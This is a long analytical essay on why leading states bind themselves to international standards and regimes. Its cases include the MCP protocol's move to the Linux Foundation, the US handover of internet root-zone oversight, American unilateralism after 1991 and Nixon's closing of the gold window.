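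In 2003, China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have needed to work with selected Chinese companies to get the encryption technology. The US government objected, major chipmakers refused to comply, and in April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. ISO's members rejected WAPI in 2006 in favor of the security standard already designed for Wi-Fi. China later got phone makers to include WAPI alongside Wi-Fi in phones sold there, but even its large market was not enough to displace a standard that the rest of the world already used.

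### AI standards in late 2026

The leading international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out early, in December 2023, but it has not locked in much. It sets out how an organization should manage its AI systems, for example by assigning responsibility and assessing risks, and an outside auditor can certify that the organization does so. A certificate is little evidence of whether a particular model is safe. The standard also creates only a weak network effect, because a company can hold two certificates much more easily than a railway can use two gauges.

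European standards bodies began drafting their own quality management standard instead of simply adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which starts from an organization's own objectives, whereas the EU's AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights. The Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and companies that follow official European standards can presume that they comply. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the full set of standards. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the delay led the EU to change the timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Europe was first with a comprehensive AI law, but companies still lack the standards they would need to build their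 products around it.

The United States and China work partly through the same international bodies. The American national standards organization runs the secretariat of the ISO and IEC committee on AI, which held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. At home, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. In February 2026 it started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. China relies more on compulsion. Since September 2025, a mandatory national standard has required AI-generated content to carry both visible labels and labels hidden in the file. Companies can apply these labels only in China, so the size of the Chinese market may not be enough to spread the rule far.

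The clearest case of increasing returns in AI standards is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, released it in November 2024. MCP becomes more useful to model developers as more tools support it, and to tool makers as more models do. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a new foundation under the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits and 10,000 active servers.

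Products from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had adopted MCP before Anthropic handed control of it to the Linux Foundation (Linux Foundation, 2025). GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* credits the protocol's rapid growth to its being open from the beginning. The handover therefore seems to have mattered more for keeping adopters than for winning them. An Amazon executive said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that a neutral home would let developers "invest confidently" in the protocol.

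Anthropic also gave up less than it might seem. The foundation's board controls budgets and admits new projects, but the same maintainers still decide how the protocol develops, and the official announcement says that for MCP "little changes." Anthropic makes its money from models, not the protocol, so a widely shared protocol probably helps its business. The arrangement resembles Ikenberry's bargain because Anthropic gave up some chances to exploit others' dependence, and they became more willing to depend on it. But Anthropic's rivals also had a protection that weaker states usually lack. Because MCP was open source, they could have copied the code and continued without Anthropic if it had abused its position.

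### Why a limit on power is different

A state that leaves a widely used communications standard mostly hurts itself, but a state that breaks a limit on its power may gain, at least at first. In the earlier example of two states with a common standard, the leader gets 10 if it stays and 2 if it leaves, a loss of 8. Suppose the two states also agree not to use AI to break into each other's computer networks, and each gets 6 while the agreement holds. If the leader secretly breaks the agreement while the other state complies, the leader gets 9, a gain of 3, unless the other state can detect the breach and respond.

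Each additional user makes a communications standard harder to leave, but each state that gives up a weapon may make that weapon more valuable to a state that secretly keeps it. Mattli and Büthe cite the political scientist Duncan Snidal's argument that adding participants harms cooperation much less in coordination problems than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the others do. Agreements to limit power are often closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, so experience with railway gauges or MCP is poor evidence that an early treaty on dangerous AI would hold.

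Governments could try to attach a limit to a standard that states already want to share. World Trade Organization rules oblige members to base technical regulations on international standards whenever possible. If an international standard included a safety test for advanced AI models, importing countries could make the test a condition of sale, and a company that refused would lose those customers. The leading state might comply for the products it exported but ignore the test for models that its military or laboratories used at home. To restrain those models too, other states would need to be able to observe them and be willing to withhold something the leader could not easily replace, such as chipmaking equipment.

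## How the United States gave up its role over the internet's root zone

Nearly every network in the world uses the same system of internet names. Until October 2016, the US government had to approve each change to the root zone, the list at the top of that system. It then gave up this role, although no other state could have taken it away. It hoped to keep other governments from controlling internet governance, so the case is a useful modern test of Ikenberry's argument.

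### What the government controlled

The domain name system (DNS) translates the names people use for websites into the numeric addresses computers use to find each other. To find www.example.org, a user's internet provider first queries a *root server* to learn which computers are responsible for .org. It then queries those computers to find example.org's own servers, which supply the address. The root servers get their answers from the *root zone*, a file that lists every top-level domain, such as .org, .com or Russia's .ru, and where to find its servers. If someone deleted .ru from the file, sites ending in .ru would gradually become unreachable by name for anyone relying on those root servers.

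Processing changes to this file is one of the three main Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions. The other two are allocating blocks of numeric addresses to regional registries and keeping the lists of codes that internet protocols use. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit founded in 1998, performed all three under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department.

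If a country wanted to change the servers for its domain, it applied to ICANN, which checked the request and passed it on. NTIA confirmed that ICANN had followed the agreed procedures, and Verisign, the American company that also runs .com, then edited the root zone file. In *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom*, Strickling (2016) called NTIA's part "largely clerical". Lawrence Strickling headed the agency and was defending its decision to give up the role, but the contract did give NTIA a limited role. NTIA had no part in managing addresses or protocol codes, and it could not reject ICANN's budget or remove its directors.

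NTIA's conduct mostly supports the description of its role as "clerical". In 2011 ICANN approved .xxx, a domain for pornography, over the objections of several governments. The US government was also unhappy, but it let the domain into the root zone. However, NTIA also chose the contractor. In March 2012 it canceled a round of bidding, saying that no proposal met its requirements, and it did not give ICANN the new contract until July. ICANN had good reason to listen to Washington because it could lose its main function this way, so "clerical" describes NTIA's approvals better than its relationship with ICANN.

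### A promise sixteen years old

The government had said from the beginning that its role would be temporary. In a June 1998 policy statement, the Commerce Department committed to letting the private sector take over leadership of the DNS, and expected to finish the handover by autumn 2000. Instead it kept renewing the contract. In 2005 it announced that it would keep its role in authorizing changes to the root zone, which looked to many governments like a broken promise.

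They had practical reasons to object. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, top-level domains are worth billions of dollars, and some, such as .gay or .islam, are politically or morally sensitive. Control over names could also be used for censorship. Several governments wanted to move the DNS to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency in which each country has one vote.

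The United States lost ground in this dispute at an ITU conference in Dubai in December 2012. By Strickling's account, 89 countries joined in a resolution to expand the ITU's authority over internet issues, which left the United States in the minority. It refused to sign the conference's treaty. Six months later Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, disclosed how extensively the United States was spying on internet traffic. The disclosures made American stewardship of the internet much harder to defend, even though the surveillance did not depend on the root zone. In October 2013 the heads of ICANN and other technical organizations called for a faster move to global oversight of the IANA functions.

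On March 14, 2014, NTIA announced that it intended to hand its role to the "global multistakeholder community", meaning the companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments that take part in running the internet. It asked ICANN to organize the drafting of a plan that had broad support and would keep the DNS secure and the internet open. NTIA also said it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental organization.

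Some UN officials seem to have overlooked this condition. According to Scoop's *UN Officials Applaud United States Intent to Transition Oversight* (2014), they welcomed the announcement as a major step toward the multilateral governance the UN had long advocated. Washington wanted the opposite, and was offering to give up its special position on the condition that no other government had one either.

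### Replacing the contract

Once ICANN no longer had a government contract to lose, someone else would have to discipline it. The drafters divided that job between the organizations that use the IANA functions and the wider ICANN community. The organizations, such as the regional address registries, would sign their own agreements with the operator and set the terms for its performance. The community would get seven powers over ICANN, including the power to reject its budget, block changes to its bylaws and remove individual directors or the whole board, and could enforce them under California law. In Strickling's view, this gave the community more control over ICANN than the US government had ever had.

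Governments remained mostly advisers, and their officials still could not be voting members of ICANN's board. The board would need a 60 percent vote, up from 50 percent, to reject advice on which governments had reached consensus, but consensus now meant that no government formally objected. Any government, including the United States, could therefore keep advice it disliked from getting the higher threshold. The governments' committee could help exercise the community powers, except in disputes over how the board had treated the committee's advice.

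This took longer than NTIA had expected. The contract was due to expire in September 2015, and that August the department extended it by a year to give the community time to finish, as CircleID's *IANA Contract Extended One Year, Announced Department of Commerce* (2015) reported. ICANN submitted the plan in March 2016, after more than 600 meetings and calls, and NTIA approved it in June.

### Opposition in Washington

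Senator Ted Cruz led the opposition, arguing that the Obama administration was giving away the internet and that Russia and China would use the opportunity to censor it. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the UN, considered the transition a colossal mistake. Donald Trump's presidential campaign opposed it too. Strickling replied that nobody had plausibly explained how the transition could lead to censorship.

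Congress had barred NTIA from spending money to give up its role. When the agency announced in August 2016 that it would let the contract expire, the advocacy group TechFreedom called this a direct violation of that ban, according to CircleID's *NTIA to Allow IANA Functions Contract to Expire October 1* (2016). Cruz wanted Congress to renew the ban in a stopgap spending bill at the end of September, but the bill passed without it.

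Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas then sued in federal court in Galveston. They argued, among other things, that the executive branch was giving away government property without Congress's consent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded two weeks earlier that the root zone file was unlikely to be government property. The judge refused to stop the transition, and the contract expired on October 1, 2016. *Last Formal Tie To Historic US Internet Control Is Cut* (Ermert, 2016) reports that Strickling announced the end of direct American oversight in a two-sentence statement.

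Congress never voted to approve the transition. But unlike most executive agreements, it was hard for the next president to undo, because a later administration could not revive the old contract on its own. ICANN would have to agree to a new one, or Congress would have to find a way to compel ICANN to accept it.

### What stayed American

The United States gave up two formal powers in 2016 and kept several other sources of influence.

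| | Before October 2016 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the root zone | NTIA approves, Verisign edits the file | Verisign edits the file at ICANN's request |
| Choice of IANA operator | NTIA awards the contract | The users of the functions make their own agreements |
| ICANN's legal home | California | California |
| The .com domain | Verisign, under an agreement with the Commerce Department | The same |
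| Root server operators | Nine of twelve are American | Nine of twelve are American |

ICANN's bylaws require it to keep its principal office in Los Angeles County, and its board cannot change this over the community's objection. ICANN therefore remains subject to American courts and has to comply with American sanctions. In August 2016, for example, a federal appeals court in Washington decided whether victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran could seize the country's .ir domain through ICANN. It ruled that they could not, partly because of the harm to others who relied on the domain.

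The root server operators include NASA, the US Army and another part of the Defense Department. American companies also have the money and staff to attend ICANN's many meetings. A central criticism of the multistakeholder model, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What's Next for ICANN in the Absence of U.S. Oversight*, is that American and other Western interests dominate it. If they do, the United States could expect private participation to protect many of the interests it had previously protected through its contract.

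### Whether it weakened the case for United Nations control

The legal scholar Kal Raustiala cites *After Victory* in his article on the transition, *Governing The Internet* (2016). The comparison is a good one, because Washington gave up its privileged position while it could still set conditions, and those conditions excluded the alternative it most disliked. Opposition to its position was growing, and it had just been outnumbered in Dubai. In a separate essay, Raustiala called this "a savvy decision" that would protect the internet's openness and resilience.

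American officials expected a gain in legitimacy. Strickling testified that some governments had used NTIA's role to justify their demands for UN control. Giving up the role would remove that argument and make it easier for friendly governments to side with the United States. Byron Holland, the head of Canada's domain registry, warned that backing out of the transition would have the opposite effect. In *We Are Protecting the Internet, Not Giving It to the United Nations* (2016), he wrote that delegations that had helped fend off authoritarian governments might not help the next time.

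Some evidence suggests that the offer changed minds. Strickling reported that almost 30 of the 89 countries from Dubai later joined the consensus among governments at ICANN to move the plan forward, though he credited American diplomacy for part of the change. The governments' committee had agreed only that it did not object to sending the plan to ICANN's board, and some members were not ready to endorse it.

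The first test of the US commitment came in June 2018, under Trump, when NTIA published a list of questions about its internet policy that included "Should the IANA Stewardship Transition be unwound?" Murphy (2018), in *US asks if it should take back control over ICANN*, found the question surprisingly direct. Cruz had earlier delayed the confirmation of NTIA's new head, David Redl, for months because he disliked Redl's answers about the transition. Brookings' *U.S. government should not reverse course on internet governance transition* advised Redl that trying to reverse it would be futile and unwise. The administration did not try, although Trump had campaigned against the transition, and many American treaty commitments are less secure than that. But the administration had little to gain from a reversal, so its restraint is better evidence that the old contract had little value than that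 the commitment was strong.

In February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Ukrainian officials asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused. He wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" (Domain Incite, *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*) and that agreed policies did not let it disconnect a country's domain unilaterally (internetnews.me, *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains*, 2022). Under the old contract, Ukraine would probably have taken the request to Washington as well. The transition spared the US government from having to either turn down a country under attack or confirm suspicions about American control of the root.

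ICANN might well have refused in 2013 too, since its policies were much the same then. The new arrangement does not seem to have reassured Russia much. In 2019, Russia passed a law providing for a national domain name system that could keep working if foreign networks cut the country off.

The UN's twenty-year review of its information society summits, in December 2025, gives the best later evidence on the demand for intergovernmental control. The resulting resolution, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, says that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". It also makes the Internet Governance Forum, which discusses internet policy but cannot make binding decisions, a permanent UN body. Some governments had wanted a separate track in the Forum where governments could negotiate recommendations. According to CircleID's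 *WSIS+20*, the Forum's supporters rejected this, and the compromise was a dialogue among governments that also includes all other stakeholders.

The resolution's wording left room for disagreement. It reaffirms "enhanced cooperation", a phrase from 2005 that many developing countries take to mean a larger role for governments. India accepted the text but insisted that states have the primary role in global decisions. The RCC, a communications organization of mostly post-Soviet states, read the text as favoring a multilateral approach.

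The United States came close to rejecting the document. It told the other negotiators that it could not support the text, and a group of leading American technology organizations wrote to the State Department urging it to keep backing the multistakeholder model. The United States eventually let the resolution pass without a vote. According to Digital Watch's record of the meeting, *Afternoon session* (2025), the American delegate objected to any standard that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet" and to passages on climate change, gender and AI. The technology organizations, which benefit from the arrangement, were therefore defending it against the government that had designed it, much as Jervis would expect of an institution that has lasted for some time.

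The American position has survived, but the transition may not be the reason. Proposals for an intergovernmental internet council had been failing since 2005, and for more than half of that time NTIA still held its contract. Increasing returns also favored the existing system, because every network gains from using the same names as the rest. The transition's clearest effect was probably to remove the American veto over the root zone as a grievance, so that in 2025 the dissatisfied governments were mainly objecting to the limited role of states in general. Much of the remaining dispute is among technical bodies. In October 2026 ICANN's board was considering a new council to oversee the root server operators, and according to Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*, the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of engineers, had raised serious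 concerns about the plan.

### A power too costly to use

The United States gave up very little that it could have used. Suppose that in 2013 it had somehow used its position to have .ru removed from the root zone. Nothing technical or contractual forces a network in Moscow to use the American-approved file. Each provider's equipment contains a short list of root server addresses, and the Russian government could have ordered providers to switch to servers with a copy of the old file. China and other countries worried about being next might have done the same. The same name could then have led to different places in different countries, and the United States would have lost its influence over every network that switched.

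Any state could see this, so the American threat was weak and the promise not to carry it out was worth little. In Ikenberry's bargain, a leader normally gives up gains it could have taken. Here the United States gave up a power that would have been largely destroyed the first time it was used, and got rid of a diplomatic burden in return.

American authorities kept the power they use in practice over domain names. In 2012 federal prosecutors in Maryland wanted to shut down Bodog.com, a gambling site whose owners had registered the name through a Canadian company. They took a court order to Verisign, which runs .com from Virginia, and Verisign redirected the name to a government notice. The prosecutors did not need control of the root zone to do this, so the 2016 transition would not have stopped them.

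## American conduct when it had no rival, 1991 to 2008

The United States sacrificed so little by giving up its role over the root zone that the case is weak evidence of how a leader behaves when restraint requires a large sacrifice. The years from the Soviet collapse in 1991 to the financial crisis of 2008 are a harder test, because no other state could then check American power. *Is American Multilateralism in Decline?* (Ikenberry, 2003) reported that the American economy grew by 27 percent between 1990 and 1998, while Europe's grew by 16 percent and Japan's by 7 percent. The United States also came to spend as much on defense as the next fourteen countries together.

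### What each side expected

Ikenberry's theory predicts more binding when the power gap is larger, so in the 2003 article he expected American support for common rules to increase under *unipolarity*, in which one great power has no equal. He also expected existing institutions to pull a reluctant administration back toward cooperation.

Many realists thought the United States had accepted limits during the Cold War because it needed allies against the Soviet Union, and they expected it to drop those limits once that need had passed. Robert Kagan, a writer on foreign policy, called multilateralism a "weapon of the weak." A 2004 Harvard Magazine article similarly contrasted the late 1940s, when Washington built the main international organizations, with the new century, when it had no serious military challenger and turned to acting alone.

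Ikenberry thought this view superficial in 2003 because it ignored the difficulties that other states could cause. But in *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of *Liberal Leviathan*, he wrote that unipolarity had "to some extent diminished" the American incentive to bind itself. This was a large concession because his theory had predicted a stronger incentive. He added that the incentive would grow if the United States came to expect its own decline.

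Many scholars in the 1990s expected American decline, but it is doubtful that American officials did. According to Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011), the prevailing view was that unipolarity would be brief, until William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that it could last for decades. Officials seem to have thought more about preventing decline than about insuring against it. *The Remaking of a Unipolar World* (Jervis 2006) describes a draft Pentagon planning paper from 1992 that proposed keeping American forces so strong that no rival would try to catch up. The draft also proposed handling problems that mattered to other states so that they would not need strong forces of their own, which might win their consent but would not limit the United States.

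### The record

The United States accepted some important commitments in these years and refused or left others, and it did both under Clinton.

| Agreement or action | American decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization | Joined in January 1995 | House 288–146, Senate 76–24 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ratified in April 1997 | Senate 74–26 |
| NATO membership for Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic | Approved in April 1998 | Senate 80–19 |
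| Ban on antipersonnel landmines | Declined to sign in September 1997 | None |
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases | Signed in 1998, rejected by President George W. Bush in 2001 | Senate 95–0 against such terms (1997) |
| International Criminal Court | Signed in 2000, disowned the signature in May 2002 | None in the Senate |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Left in June 2002 | None |
| Invasion of Iraq | Invaded in March 2003 without Security Council approval | House 296–133, Senate 77–23 (2002) |

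The World Trade Organization probably restricted American policy more than any other new commitment. Under the earlier trade agreement, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. Under the WTO, a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, rejected it. Other governments wanted this partly because Washington had been using its own trade law, Section 301, to punish practices that it alone had judged unfair. The United States gave up much of that freedom and obtained rules on services, farm trade and patents that other countries would have to follow. This is close to the exchange of restraint for consent that Ikenberry describes. Congress kept the right to vote every five years on leaving, but the House rejected withdrawal 363 to 56 in 2000 and 338 to 86 in 2005.

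The Chemical Weapons Convention required less of the United States. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, so the treaty mainly required others to do the same. The implementing law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. NATO enlargement committed the United States to defend three more countries. It extended American influence but hardly limited how Washington could use its power.

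The United States often refused agreements because of disputes over exemptions. The Senate's 1997 resolution opposed any climate agreement that required cuts from industrial countries without also setting commitments for developing ones. Clinton wanted an exception to the landmine ban for Korea, where American and South Korean forces relied on mines. At the negotiations on the International Criminal Court, American officials wanted the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, to control which cases went forward. They did not get this, and in 1998 the United States was one of seven countries that voted against the court's statute, while 120 voted for it. The Senate also rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

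Ikenberry argues that the treaties on offer had changed more than the United States had. The postwar agreements protected American freedom of action through vetoes, weighted votes and escape clauses, and the newer ones offered fewer of these. Moravcsik, in *Why Is U.S. Human Rights Policy So Unilateralist?*, notes that the landmine and criminal court treaties did not allow reservations, which let a state exempt itself from part of a treaty. Ikenberry also notes that the United States had roughly 150 multilateral treaties in force in 1950, 400 in 1980 and almost 600 in 2000. Governments were proposing more treaties, so the United States could reject more of them without becoming any less willing to join.

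These counts give a minor technical agreement the same weight as a world court. A change in the terms also doesn't explain the decisions that mattered most for security. Bush used an exit clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, an old agreement with Moscow that limited defenses against nuclear missiles. The Security Council is also an old institution, and the United States has a veto there, but a veto can only block action, and in 2003 the United States needed the Council's approval. Clinton had already gone to war over Kosovo in 1999 without that approval, although he had NATO's.

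### What the two Iraq wars cost

If legitimacy saves a leader money, the United States should have paid more for cooperation in 2003 than in 1991. In November 1990 the Security Council voted 12 to 2, with China abstaining, to authorize force to remove Iraqi troops from Kuwait. The war cost $61.1 billion, of which allies contributed $54.1 billion, or 89 percent, according to the House Budget Committee Democratic Caucus' *Lindsey is in the Ball Park* (2002). About $2.1 billion of the remaining $7 billion came from the US budget, and the rest was equipment that American forces had lost or used up and chose not to replace.

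The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, put the allied share lower by counting more of the war's cost. It estimated in May 1991 that the total could exceed $100 billion if it included about $50 billion to raise, equip and maintain the forces involved. American taxpayers had paid to create those forces, and allied contributions covered only their use. Washington also made concessions that these accounts leave out, such as forgiving about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt. But GAO reported that European and other governments pledged $16.1 billion to Turkey, Jordan, Egypt and other countries hurt by the embargo on Iraq.

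At most part of the allied money was a reward for legitimacy. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates gave about $37 billion of it. Iraq had occupied Kuwait and was threatening the other two, so they had good reason to pay even without a UN vote. The remaining $17 billion came almost entirely from Japan and Germany. Bennett, Lepgold and Unger, in *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War* (1994), found that Japan's contribution fits its dependence on the American alliance. It may therefore have been a payment for protection, like West Germany's earlier support for the dollar. Even if legitimacy explains the whole $17 billion, that is 28 percent of the cost of the war, compared with the 89 percent that allies paid in total.

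The United States paid for most of the 2003 Iraq war itself. Congress provided roughly $600 billion for Iraq through the 2008 budget year. Other donors pledged about $13 billion for reconstruction in October 2003, much of it in loans. Cooperation was also harder to buy than in 1991, when Turkey let American aircraft attack Iraq from its bases. This time Washington offered Turkey about $6 billion in grants, with the option of larger loans, to let American troops invade from its territory, but the Turkish parliament failed to approve the plan in March 2003.

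But the wars differed in ways unrelated to the Security Council. The first lasted 43 days and restored a government that Iraq had overthrown. The second removed a government and led to years of occupation, which accounts for most of the $600 billion. Before the second war, the Democratic staff had estimated that an invasion with 250,000 troops would cost $48 billion to $60 billion before interest. If allies had paid 89 percent of that, the United States would have saved $43 billion to $53 billion, less than a tenth of what it eventually spent. To save much more, it would have needed allies to help pay for the occupation too.

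It is also unclear whether a Security Council vote would have won the allies' support. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *International Relations Theory and the Case against Unilateralism*, distinguish objections to acting without approval from objections to the policy itself. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, said he would oppose an invasion whatever the Council decided, so a vote would probably not have produced another German payment. In September 2002, by contrast, Saudi Arabia's permission to use bases and airspace apparently depended on a Council resolution.

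The Bush administration evidently saw some value in UN approval. It took its case to the United Nations in September 2002, and it later justified the war by existing UN resolutions instead of its own new doctrine of preventive force. When it could not get explicit approval, it invaded anyway. Legitimacy probably saved the United States money in 1991, but the comparison cannot show that it saved anywhere near $54 billion.

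### Opposition without a counterweight

No military coalition formed against the United States in these years. Brooks and Wohlforth explain this with balance-of-power theory itself. The other great powers were far from the United States and close to each other, so they had more reason to worry about their neighbors. They would have had to coordinate a large military buildup against a single government that was spending less than 4 percent of its national product on defense and could easily spend more. The United States was also already dominant, whereas earlier coalitions had formed to stop a state from becoming dominant.

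Some realists replied that states were resisting in quieter ways. Robert Pape and T. V. Paul called this *soft balancing*, the use of mostly nonmilitary tools, such as diplomatic coalitions at the United Nations, to delay or frustrate a stronger state's policies. Brooks and Wohlforth examined four cases that supporters often cite. They concluded that Russia helped Iran's nuclear program for money, and that its partnerships with China and India were about arms sales and regional problems such as terrorism. The European Union was improving its joint forces to deal with crises like those in the Balkans. Only opposition to the Iraq war might have been a response to American unilateralism, and Schröder's position makes even that case doubtful.

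Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?*, suggest that the dispute over Iraq is better understood by separating a state's attitude to the military balance from its attitude to the rest of the international order, including its rules and institutions. They call a state "reformist" if it likes the balance but wants different rules, whether or not the changes are improvements. A leader can therefore try to revise an order that it built. They think the Bush administration was doing this, and that its allies opposed the war to defend existing rules without wanting to reduce American military power.

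This would explain why France and Germany resisted the invasion but did not arm against the United States. Their motives are hard to separate, though. A French diplomat quoted by Ikenberry said that no nation should be allowed to "do what it wants, when it wants, where it wants." That could reflect a wish to defend the Security Council or to contain American power. President Jacques Chirac, who argued that a community with only one dominant power was dangerous, probably wanted both. Whatever their motives, opponents of the war could withhold the Council's approval but could not use the Council to stop the invasion.

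### Power, institutions and ideology

Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, ask how much of American policy after 2001 was due to the Bush administration and how much to unipolarity. Jervis attributes much of it to power. He finds it odd that the state with the most to gain from the existing order was trying to change it, but argues that no rival could stop it and that a state with worldwide interests sees threats everywhere. He compares the United States to Rome, which could never establish stable frontiers because each expansion created new ones.

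Jervis also explains why such a state would dislike general rules. Law applies equally to everyone, but a leader that expects to use force on others' behalf wants a special role. American soldiers would do much of the fighting, and other states might use the International Criminal Court to embarrass Washington. This accounts well for the refusal to join the court but less well for the timing of the wider change, because the United States was about as dominant in 2000 as in 2002. Jervis says that American governments in the 1990s used force mainly to preserve the existing order. He attributes part of the later shift to the September 11 attacks and to Bush's religious convictions, so unipolarity seems to have made the shift possible but not necessary.

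Moravcsik explains American reluctance to accept international human rights law mainly by domestic causes. He argues that four things make a state reluctant: great power, a stable democracy, conservative views on rights, and institutions that let small groups block a treaty. The United States is the only country with all four. A stable democracy, like Britain in 1950, has little use for such treaties as insurance. Presidents of both parties were rarely reluctant to join human rights treaties, and most of the opposition came from the Senate.

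Moravcsik's figures count against a simple explanation based on power. The Senate ratified no binding human rights treaties in the 1950s and one in each of the next three decades, but four in the early 1990s, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Moravcsik suggests this was because the United States no longer had to protect anticommunist dictators. However, the Senate usually attached so many reservations that ratification had no domestic effect, so these commitments constrained the United States very little.

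His account does not extend easily to the other refusals. The vote on climate terms was 95 to 0, so a small blocking group did not decide it. Bush left the missile treaty on his own authority, and large majorities in Congress authorized the Iraq war. Public opinion doesn't explain the refusals either. In a survey that Ikenberry cites, 61 percent of Americans said the United States should not respond to international crises without its allies' support, and a clear majority favored ratifying the Kyoto Protocol.

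Brooks and Wohlforth examine whether other states could have punished the United States for acting alone. In *World Out of Balance* (2008), they conclude that the United States faced no strong constraint on its security policy from rival coalitions, economic dependence, or the need for a good reputation or legitimacy. They had recommended restraint in 2002 and began a paper the next year to show that outside constraints made it necessary, but they could not find the evidence. Their finding is more persuasive because they had set out to show the opposite and were critics of Bush's foreign policy.

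If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, the United States had little to lose by breaking security rules, so its promises to follow them were worth little. But they do not show that acting alone was wise. The occupation of Iraq was enormously expensive even though no coalition punished the United States for it. Their conclusion also applies only to security policy, and trade was different.

### Where restraint held

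The United States accepted limits on chemical weapons, which concern security, and refused limits on greenhouse gases, which mostly concern the economy. The balance of obligations fits both decisions better than the subject of the agreements does. The chemical weapons treaty required other states to give up weapons that the United States was already destroying, while the Kyoto Protocol would have required large American cuts and none from China or India. The United States showed the least restraint over the use of force, where it believed it could act without much help and other states could do little in return.

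The Bush administration's steel tariffs suggest that the ability to retaliate mattered too. In March 2002 Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. The World Trade Organization issued its final ruling against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods, choosing products from states that Bush needed to win in the next election. He lifted his tariffs in December, though he had invaded Iraq nine months earlier over the objections of France and Germany.

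## How leaders leave the regimes they designed, from 1971 to 2026

Bush's steel tariffs broke trade rules for about twenty months before he lifted them. The United States has abandoned other rules it helped write, and for much longer, usually without resigning from the organization. A state can leave a regime in four ways: it can formally withdraw by giving notice, openly break a rule while remaining a member, block one of the organization's bodies from within (for example, by refusing to appoint its judges), or stop paying its dues.

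A state that withdraws loses its vote, while one that breaks a rule keeps its vote but gives other members grounds to retaliate. Blocking is easiest where decisions need consensus, because one refusal is enough. Defunding gives the most leverage to the largest contributor, which is usually the leader. But even the largest contributor can lose its General Assembly vote if it falls two years behind on its United Nations dues, although a permanent member would keep its Security Council veto.

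Formal withdrawals are a poor measure of how often a leader leaves. The United States had withdrawn from 18 international organizations before 2026, according to the political science website Good Authority. The *ExitUS Dataset* uses a much wider definition and lists more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the United States withdrew support from an international agreement or organization.

### Closing the gold window

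At Bretton Woods the United States had promised to sell gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce. The promise was easy to keep in 1949, when it held about $25 billion in gold. But American aid, investment and military spending sent dollars abroad, and other countries wanted them for trade and as reserves. By the summer of 1971 the American gold stock had fallen to about $10 billion, while foreign governments and central banks held more than $30 billion in dollar claims. The economist Robert Triffin had identified the problem by 1960. The world economy needed a growing supply of dollars, but every additional dollar abroad made the promise of gold harder to believe.

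On August 15, 1971, President Nixon announced that the United States would stop exchanging dollars for gold, a step known as "closing the gold window". He also imposed a 10 percent surcharge on about half of American imports. He and his advisers had decided this over a weekend at Camp David without consulting American allies. The head of the International Monetary Fund learned of it shortly before the broadcast.

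This was an open breach. The Fund's members had to keep their currencies close to agreed values, and the United States had met that obligation by buying and selling gold. A working party of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade also found the surcharge incompatible with American tariff commitments, but neither organization punished the United States.

John Connally, the Treasury secretary, used the surcharge to get other governments to raise the value of their currencies, which would make American exports cheaper. In December, ten governments agreed on new exchange rates at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. The yen rose by about 17 percent against the dollar and the German mark by about 14 percent. The official price of gold rose to $38, and Nixon dropped the surcharge but did not start selling gold again. The exchange rates lasted little more than a year. The United States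 devalued the dollar again in February 1973, and in March the main European governments let their currencies float against it. An amendment to the Fund's articles made floating legal in 1978.

The Fund survived the loss of its central rule and concentrated on lending to countries in difficulty and reviewing their policies. The dollar still made up more than half of the world's disclosed foreign exchange reserves in 2025. The United States' share of votes in the Fund had fallen to about 16.5 percent by then, but members had raised the required majority for quota changes from 80 to 85 percent, so the United States could still block a change alone.

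The voting rule helped the United States as its position weakened, as Ikenberry says early rules should, but the gold promise became more expensive to keep. The gold promise also gives some support to Trachtenberg's argument that institutions can be destabilizing, because each central bank had reason to ask for its gold before the others did.

### An appeals court without judges

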